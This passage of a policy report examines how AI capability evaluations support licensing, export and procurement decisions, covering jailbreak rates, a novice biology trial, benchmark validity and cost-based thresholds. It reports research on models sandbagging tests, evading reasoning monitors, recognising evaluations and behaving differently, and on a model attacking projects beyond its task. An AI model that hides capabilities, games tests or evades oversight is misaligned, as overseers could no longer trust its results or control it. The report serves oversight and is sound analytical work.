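Evaluators who only switch off the safeguards may still underestimate the danger, because a thief with plenty of time and money can train the model further or build better tools for it. To correct this, evaluators need stronger elicitation, including the kind of further training that a capable thief would try. A less capable thief, by contrast, might struggle even to pay for the computers needed to run the model.

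For a hosted product, which users reach through the developer's servers, the danger also depends on how often users get past the safeguards and how quickly the developer notices and stops them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without safeguards completes an attack 60% of the time, and that 5% of attempts get past the safeguards of the released version. An attempt on the released version then succeeds 3% of the time. If each attempt is independent and nobody intervenes, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the attacker's account after two attempts, the chance is about 6%.

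The test without safeguards measured only the 60%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it. Evaluators of a hosted product should therefore give skilled testers time to develop jailbreaks, leave the monitoring running, and record how many attempts the testers make before someone stops them.

Testing without safeguards can still save a regulator some work. If a model fails a dangerous-capability test even with strong elicitation and no safeguards, the hosted version will probably fail too, so there is little point in spending weeks trying to jailbreak it. If the model succeeds, the hosted version may or may not succeed, depending on whether its safeguards hold.

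Good test results with safeguards on do not show that a model would be safe if stolen. A model that refuses every harmful request on the developer's website may help freely once a thief has removed its safeguards. A government deciding how well a developer must guard its model weights should therefore rely little on tests of the public product.

### Users who are not experts

How far a result extrapolates also depends on the user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this in biology, the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS describes. Leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, and the trial tested whether this translated into help for people with almost no laboratory experience.

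The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Both groups spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour course in using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques.

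Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks in the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had expected 27% and 12%.

With so few successes in either group, this comparison can't rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with some harm to performance, no effect or a substantial benefit. For the core sequence as a whole, the same analysis gives an estimate of 1.32.

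Other results point to modest help. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. It did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69% against 55%, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models helped less with assembling DNA, where they often gave the wrong sequences and reagents. An expert would probably have noticed many of these mistakes, but a novice may not know enough to question the answer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

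The trial is good evidence that beating experts on a biology benchmark does not show how much a model will help a novice with lab work. A regulator that had used the benchmarks to estimate that help in 2025 would probably have overestimated it.

The trial also does not prove that models now on the market are safe. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The researchers made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to combine them into one continuous project. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test a public product with those protections. An export authority would also learn little from the trial about trained scientists in a state laboratory, who could tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues warn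 against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### Results that go out of date

If a model completes an attack in a test, the same weights will still be capable of it later, but a model that fails may later succeed without any change to its weights because someone has written a better agent program. A developer that relies on a failure to justify lighter protection should therefore repeat the test when better tools appear.

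A result showing that an American model can complete an attack may become less useful to an export authority over time, even if the model can still do it. A foreign competitor may begin offering a model that can do the same, and a control on the American model would then achieve much less. A licensing authority has to follow the safeguards, which may improve when the developer fixes a weakness or fail when someone publishes a new jailbreak. A buyer has to watch for updates to the product. Developers may also start training for a test once important decisions depend on it, in which case a later score means something different from an earlier one.

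### How often benchmark designers check

Published AI benchmarks lack much of the evidence that Kane's method calls for. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

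Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a small difference between two models means anything. In 39% of the benchmarks, designers chose questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain, which makes it harder to generalise from the scores. For example, the American school mathematics exam AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score doesn't predict how it would cope with larger numbers. Extrapolating to real-world performance is even less reliable, because fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

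Some designers do not make clear what they are measuring. About 78% of the papers defined the ability or quality being measured, but Bean and colleagues considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Their examples include "harmlessness", a term a regulator might well want to put into a rule.

These figures describe academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and dangerous-capability suites may be better or worse. The reviewers also made judgement calls, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well. Even so, governments should not assume that a published benchmark comes with evidence for their intended use. Gaps in coverage can be as serious as weak evidence. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 public benchmark questions that found none covering evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so a regulator could learn nothing about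 these abilities from a good average on those benchmarks.

### The validity case

Three researchers at Ashoka University in India have proposed that institutions should have to set out this kind of argument in a written "validity case" (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). It states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for the claim, what could undermine it and why the evidence applies in the setting at hand. It also names who is responsible for the claim and which changes would require a new assessment.

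The method was designed for AI systems that make claims about people. Its main example is an employer whose model predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and whose managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The prediction may be accurate, but people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions, so it doesn't support a claim about anyone's character. Extending the method to dangerous-capability evaluations seems reasonable, because a government that moves from "completed a simulated attack" to "too dangerous for foreign customers" makes a similar leap.

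An assessor can reach one of four findings, each with its own consequence:

- If the claim has no clear meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. A rule for "state-of-the-art" models would have this problem if nobody defined the term.
- If the claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, the institution must get better evidence, narrow the use or hold off. An export control based only on the simulated attack belongs here until someone tests the alternatives.
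- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on it for that use alone. The attack result could justify tighter security for the weights without justifying a ban on the hosted product.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions. This could happen if the record showed that the model had found the target file without breaking in.

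Mukundan and colleagues also make the provider of a system responsible for supplying evidence about the system's abilities and known limits, and the institution using it responsible for showing that the evidence applies to its own decision. In a purchase, a vendor could supply its cyber evaluation results, but the agency would still have to show how they relate to its own work.

The proposal is untested, and it acknowledges that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. An official who has already decided to restrict a model could probably fill one in convincingly. Reviewers would need enough expertise and independence to reject a weak case, and access to any secret criteria, such as the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. Still, the template would make purpose drift (the gradual reuse of results without a fresh check) much easier to notice, because a new decision would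 need a new claim.

### When officials cannot wait

Officials can fairly reply that they will never have all this evidence in time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Waiting is also a decision, and if a dangerous model's weights are about to become public, later evidence will come too late because the weights cannot be recalled. The educational testing guidance makes some allowance for this. It accepts provisional judgements and recognises that people may have to work with less data where data are expensive to collect.

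Safety teams sometimes have good reason to act before every inference has strong support. They can justify using a simulated attack when a real one would be illegal, or restricting a model for a few weeks while testers examine a serious jailbreak. The case for acting early is strongest when a mistake would be hard to reverse and the missing evidence would take months to collect.

Urgency is a much weaker excuse for skipping evidence that takes days to gather. Anthropic published a comparison of Fable 5 with other models 18 days after the June export order, and a government testing centre with access to the models could presumably do something similar. Urgency also doesn't excuse testing a version without safeguards and describing the result as a finding about the public product, because officials can say which version they tested without delaying anything. An agency buying software seldom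 faces an emergency, since it can usually try the product before signing a long contract.

Mukundan and colleagues suggest that, when evidence is uncertain, decision-makers ask whether the same action would be justified under each credible reading of it. After the simulated attack, better protection for the weights is justified whether the hosted safeguards are strong or weak, because someone who stole the weights would not face those safeguards. Cutting off every foreign customer makes sense only if the safeguards are weak and those customers cannot get the same help elsewhere. Officials who order it before checking either condition should give the order an early expiry date and start the missing tests the same day.

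## How developers and vendors respond when results have consequences

A company has a reason to influence a test result when it knows what the result will decide. A developer facing a licence requirement or an export control gains from a low capability score, while a vendor that wants a government contract usually gains from a high one. Officials can also prefer a particular result. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

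### Who gains from which result

| Decision | Capability result that helps the company | Safeguard result that helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release licence | Low | Strong protection |
| Export control | Low for its own model, high for foreign rivals | Strong protection |
| Agency buying a security tool | High | Few refusals of legitimate work |
| Agency buying a general assistant | High on office tasks, unremarkable on dangerous ones | Strong protection with few needless refusals |

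Foreign availability weakens the case for an export control, so Anthropic stood to gain if its comparison showed Kimi K2.7 doing well against Fable 5. The comparison may still be right, but someone other than Anthropic should repeat it.

A company can face several of these decisions at once. It might want to convince an agency that may buy its model that the model is excellent at finding flaws in code, and to convince the Commerce Department that the model adds little for a foreign attacker. Both claims can be true, since finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack. But the company has a reason to try harder on the agency's test than on the Commerce Department's. An official who sees both results should check whether the model had the same tools and budget in each test.

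However, developers sometimes want their models to look powerful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. A reputation for building the most powerful model attracts customers, and OpenAI largely chose which restrictions followed. It would have had much more to lose if a Critical rating automatically meant being refused a licence.

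Governments have their own interests. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said the focus areas of its testing centre, CAISI, include shaping the international environment "to support the adoption of U.S. AI" and tracking competition with China. A centre with those goals may not be a neutral judge of Chinese models. Even if every number it reported were accurate, it could favour American suppliers through its choice of subjects, budgets and comparison models.

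There is no public evidence that CAISI has chosen benchmarks to favor one side, and it committed to them before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a tester can still commit in advance to tests it expects to suit one side. V4 Pro's weak result on CAISI's private PortBench could mean that DeepSeek had trained on the public tests, or that PortBench happens to suit American models. An independent body with access to PortBench could investigate.

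### Inflated scores

Training on test material is a well-documented source of inflated scores. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, cite cases involving GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading models. It need not be deliberate, because developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web and published test questions come with it. In their model, a question's power to distinguish between the best models is

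power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches the capability of the best models. Exposure runs from 0, for a question that neither developers nor models could have predicted, to 1, for a completely predictable one. A question of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.6 therefore keeps 40% of its power.

A company can also submit a version that differs from its product. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

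### Deflated scores

A low score is much easier to produce than a high one. A developer can't quickly give a model new hacking skills, but it can get a poor result by putting little effort into eliciting the skills the model already has. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer did this deliberately or was just rushed. No developer is publicly known to have done this to escape a restriction, but that is only mildly reassuring because there have been very few such restrictions.

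The model itself may also underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which frontier models did badly on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their general performance. It also cites 2024 research in which some models underperformed strategically as part of spontaneous scheming.

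*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more worrying experiment. Researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions and told it that the task stood in for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would suggest it could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43% of the questions. After the researchers trained it on synthetic documents stating that the evaluation had real consequences and that high performance would bring a penalty, it underperformed on 96%.

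The researchers gave the model a reason to fail, so the 96% does not show how often commercial models do this. But the set-up resembles licensing. If governments restrict models with high scores, laws and news reports will describe this, and developers will train later models on that text. Nobody knows whether a small amount of such material among trillions of words would have any effect.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation, can be hard to catch. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors that read its reasoning, OpenAI found that the model could underperform without the monitors detecting it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that humans could instruct a model to do worse on dangerous-capability assessments, or that a model could choose to. There is no public record of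 a developer submitting a sandbagging model to a government.

### Products designed to fit a limit

Chip exports are the clearest case of a vendor designing products to stay under a threshold. The American rule of October 2022 covered chips that reached both a processing limit and a data-transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's A100 did. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version with a transfer speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later produced the H800, a similar variant of the more powerful H100, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

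In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer-speed test and relied on processing performance and density, which brought both chips under export control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power than the H100 but faster memory, which helps when running a trained model. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

Nvidia followed the rules throughout. Each limit covered only some of the properties that make a chip useful, so the company could reduce those properties and keep or improve the others.

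A developer could similarly tune a model to score just below a capability limit. If the developer passes a biology test by removing the model's ability to help with dangerous pathogens, the rule has worked as the government intended. The rule fails if the score drops but the model remains just as dangerous, perhaps because the changes only affect questions that resemble the test.

No one has publicly documented an AI model designed to fit under a capability threshold. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so developers can't design a model to fall just below it, but they can do this with the EU's published limit on training compute. An unusual number of models just below a limit would suggest that developers are designing to it, although there may be too few frontier models each year for the pattern to show.

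### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Several groups have since measured how well models can tell tests from real use, but their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones in a collection of 746. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family. Because the models were asked directly, these results don't show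 whether a model would consider the question, or act on the answer, during an ordinary test.

Other measurements look for signs that a model is aware of being tested when nobody has asked it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real conversations. When OpenAI simulated internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

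The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. In the work by OpenAI and Apollo, suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which telling Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the work very tentative.

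*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *SayDo* (2026), a study of robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

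Knowing it is being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real uses of Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was checking their resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the study is a good reason not to assume that awareness always improves a model's results.

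Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as a behaviour's rate in tests minus its rate in comparable real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, so it schemes in 25% of real cases. It would still pass a rule that allows scheming in 10% of tests. Running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be distorted in the same way.

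Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, and much less concerns capabilities they might hide. A model's awareness of being tested does not undermine a genuine success in a capability test, but it makes a failure even harder to interpret. Licensing and export authorities would often clear a model on the basis of such failures.

An evaluator may sometimes have to report that it learned too little, and a licensing rule that recognises only a pass or a fail doesn't allow for that result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of one such case, Apollo's preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

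### Held-out tests

Held-out tests keep their questions from developers to stop them training models on the test material. DualChem is the first benchmark from a partnership between Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, and the NIST centre, now called CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, curated by experts and reviewed by PhD-level evaluators, that have both legitimate and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use.

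Those scores are low enough for the test to measure improvement, but FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether 67% is alarming. Scale wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but a question-and-answer test can't measure that unless novices take part, as the laboratory trial in biology showed.

The secrecy of the questions also depends on who holds them. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen DualChem, but a government that used the benchmark for licensing would need firm separation between the two companies.

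NIST launched a broader programme of held-out tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Data providers submit unpublished datasets and tasks, model providers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral host. It plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty and eventually to run hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST (2026) lists image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of which tests a dangerous capability. The same system could later host dangerous-capability tests. But participation is voluntary, so developers would still choose which version of a model to submit. A developer that could submit repeatedly might also learn about the hidden questions from its scores.

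Held-out tests also need constant renewal. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacements get disproportionately more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions that are hard enough. Private test producers capture only part of the public benefit and so invest too little, which is a reasonable argument for public funding.

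Even an excellent held-out test does nothing about sandbagging, since a model can give a wrong answer to a question it has never seen.

### Independent elicitation, re-testing and penalties

Officials are better protected against misleadingly low scores when someone with no stake in the outcome does the elicitation. If outside testers elicit a capability that the developer reported it couldn't, the developer's test was too weak. If they also fail, officials can be somewhat more confident that the model lacks the capability, though it may still be sandbagging.

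Outside testers need time, skilled staff, computing power and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They may also need to train the model further, which could create more places for its weights to leak from. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Three days is enough to find some problems, but probably not to rule out a capability that a determined attacker could draw out over months.

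After release, testers could choose products at random, get them through an ordinary customer account, and repeat part of the evaluation suite. This would catch a company that submitted one model and sold another. Re-testing costs money, though. Normal updates can also change a score, so a discrepancy should lead to an inquiry before any penalty.

A fine deters misreporting only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the expected gain. If regulators caught one misreport in ten and imposed the EU AI Act's fine of 3% of annual turnover, the expected fine would be 0.3% of turnover, or about one day's revenue. A developer might easily earn more than that by releasing a model a week earlier. Frequent re-testing would raise the chance of detection.

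Penalties work best for misreporting facts that an investigator can check, such as which version of the model the company submitted, what tools the model had and whether the company left out unfavourable runs. They are a poor response to weak elicitation alone, because a careful developer may honestly fail to find a capability that someone else finds later.

### What developers may stop sharing

Developers first gave the American centre access to their models for feedback on safety, but the head of BIS later pointed to the centre when a House committee questioned him about the Fable 5 order. A developer could reasonably conclude that whatever it shows the government's testers may later support a restriction. Companies that test each other's products may draw a similar lesson, since the order followed Amazon's report.

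So far there is little sign that developers in general are disclosing less. OpenAI published Astra's system card less than three months after the order, with some damaging findings. In simulations, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack open-source software projects outside the scope of its task. But OpenAI disclosed this under a system with no pass mark, and might have disclosed less if a licence had depended on the results.

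Omissions are also hard to detect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness appeared to shape a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. The company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. There is no evidence that fear of regulation explains the omission, but a developer would hesitate to volunteer such an estimate if officials could use it to block a release.

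A government can require developers to disclose certain facts, but it is harder to compel the candour that makes technical cooperation useful. American aviation offers a partial model. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

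Anonymity would rarely work for frontier AI because so few companies build the models, but leniency might. The government could promise not to fine a developer for a weakness it reports promptly and fixes, while keeping the power to restrict a model that is still dangerous. It could also separate the staff who give developers confidential feedback from those who gather evidence for licensing and export decisions. That would mean hiring two teams from a small pool of specialists, which the centre could hardly do on its present budget.

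## Where to set the threshold for each decision

Even when a developer has submitted the right model and made a real effort to elicit its abilities, officials have to set a threshold, which is how worrying a result must be before they act on it. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so two authorities can reasonably use the same suite with different thresholds.

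### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything officials know about it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If officials restrict the model, there is a 1 − p chance that they have made a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If they leave it alone, the expected cost is pM. Restriction is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

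p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability has to exceed. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, whether the costs are in millions or billions.

F is everything people lose when officials restrict a harmless model, including the developer's revenue and a hospital's chance to use the model to find security flaws. M is the harm that a restriction would have prevented, minus the losses it would have caused. If attackers could do the same damage with another model, that damage does not count towards M, because the restriction would not have prevented it.

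Both costs vary with the decision. Refusing a licence deprives every user of the model, so F is large, and M includes harm by any member of the public. An export control has a smaller F because domestic users keep the model, but M is also smaller because it includes only harm that foreign users could do with this model and not with another. An agency that rejects a product can usually buy the next best one, so its F is often small enough that it can sensibly reject a product on fairly weak suspicion.

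### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test is right 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The test correctly flags 45 dangerous models and wrongly flags 95 harmless ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are dangerous. This is much lower than the 90% many people would expect, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1.

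If missing a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/20, or 5%, probability that the model is dangerous, and officials should restrict a flagged model. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and officials should not restrict it.

Now suppose a miss would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, but attackers could do 95% of that harm with other available models. A restriction would prevent only the remaining 5%, so M falls from 19 to 0.95 times F, and the threshold for restricting the model rises to about 51%. An export authority should then not restrict the flagged model, even though the test result is the same as before.

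All these figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of new models is dangerous. The table shows what happens to a flagged model as we change one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Chance of danger after a positive result | Bar of 5% | Bar of 50% | Bar of 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Restrict | Leave | Leave |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 69% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
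| 1% of models are dangerous | 8% | Restrict | Leave | Leave |
| 0.1% of models are dangerous | 0.9% | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| The test flags 1% of harmless models | 83% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| The test flags 20% of harmless models | 19% | Restrict | Leave | Leave |
| The test catches only 60% of dangerous models | 24% | Restrict | Leave | Leave |

The decision to restrict at the 5% bar is fairly robust, because it holds as long as more than about 0.6% of models are dangerous. The decisions to leave the model alone are more fragile. For example, if restricting a safe model is as bad as leaving a dangerous one alone, a flagged model reaches the bar set for that case when 10% of models are dangerous instead of 5%, and nobody can currently tell which of those rates is right.

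The estimate of availability, meaning the share of the harm that attackers could do by other means, can also reverse the decision. With the other assumptions unchanged, restricting the model is worthwhile only if that share is below about 89%. An official who raised the estimate from 80% to 95% should therefore decide against a restriction, so an export authority has good reason to spend money on measuring availability.

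A second positive test would raise the chance of danger from 32% to 81% if the two tests' errors were independent. Two suites with similar tasks and tools will probably share many errors, so the actual increase would be smaller.

Officials can also change the score that counts as a positive result. Suppose a model that completes at least half the tasks gets flagged, which gives the error rates in the example. Raising the cut to 70% of the tasks might catch only 60% of the dangerous models but flag only 2% of the harmless ones. Across 1,000 models, the total costs would be:

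| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if M = 19F | Total cost if M = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict at 50% of tasks | 5 | 95 | 190F | 100F |
| Restrict at 70% of tasks | 20 | 19 | 399F | 39F |
| Never restrict | 50 | 0 | 950F | 50F |

The lower threshold is clearly better when misses are very harmful. When misses and false alarms are equally harmful, using it is twice as bad as ignoring the test. A government that copies a developer's threshold into a decision where errors have different consequences could therefore do worse than if it had no test.

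### Why developers act when they "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model reaches Critical capability. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, which its system card describes as a precaution.

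OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. While still testing Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

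Firmer evidence followed 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that version too, and it also found and used two unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical.

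The basic rule explains why OpenAI did not wait for this evidence. If the suspicion had been wrong, the company would have lost a few weeks of some internal work. If it had been right and OpenAI had carried on as before, a model able to break into well-protected systems would have been running under weaker controls. When M is that much larger than F, a modest probability is enough to justify precautions. The new monitoring does add computing overhead, though, which Constantin (2026) puts at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

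Anthropic has used the same reasoning for biology. In May 2025 it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. The threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training. It was a forerunner of Anthropic's current CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. A further threshold, CB-2, covers novel ones.

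Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes some of the evidence, which came from expert teams who worked with the model and wrote reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees with the decision and thinks the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but wants to know what number would have triggered it.

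Even supporters of precaution don't take "cannot rule out" literally, because it would then cover any chance above zero, however small. In practice it seems to mean that the developer can't show that the probability is low enough. How low it must be is a matter of judgement, and the developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included an updated threshold for novel weapons.

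### Can a government prohibit a model on that basis?

There is a reasonable case for requiring developers to show that their models are safe. The public suffers the same harm from a dangerous model whether a company or a government failed to stop it. The developer also has most of the evidence, and it has little reason to look for signs of danger if regulators must prove the danger. Medicines regulators deal with this problem by making manufacturers show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

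Applied literally, however, the standard would allow a government to ban almost anything. In the worked example, a model that passes the test still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, because 5 of the 860 models that pass are dangerous. Better testing would lower that figure, but no test will bring it to zero. An agency would also gain more power to prohibit models by testing them badly, because a poor test leaves more doubt.

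A Critical classification also has much milder consequences than a prohibition. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, it added safeguards and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, then released the model that same month. A prohibition would have denied the model to everyone. Evidence that justifies extra safeguards may be far too weak to justify a ban, because F is much larger for a ban.

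The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that relies on independent auditors, deals with weak evidence by limiting how long an order can last. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, but that order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

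A shorter order helps mainly because officials can learn more in the meantime, as OpenAI did between August 7 and September 1. Shortening the order does not by itself lower the threshold, since it reduces both the harm from a false alarm and the harm the order prevents.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which sets stricter conditions for government action. The leaked text would allow a block only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for harm but lets the Secretary act before a court rules.

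Critics of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill told Stanciuc (2026) that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government, in a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the text, but the part it admitted was imprecise is about state laws.

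Anthropic restricts its own models on suspicion but asks the government for much stronger evidence. This is a little awkward but can be consistent, because a company that restricts itself too readily mostly hurts itself, while a government could use a loose standard against a company it dislikes. A judge's approval seems a sensible condition for a long ban, but the FRONTIER Act's approach suits uncertain evidence better in the first few weeks of an emergency. A finding that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out can justify further tests and perhaps a short pause. For a longer ban, officials should have to show that the danger is probable enough to outweigh the harm a ban would do.

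### Fixed, relative and expert-set thresholds

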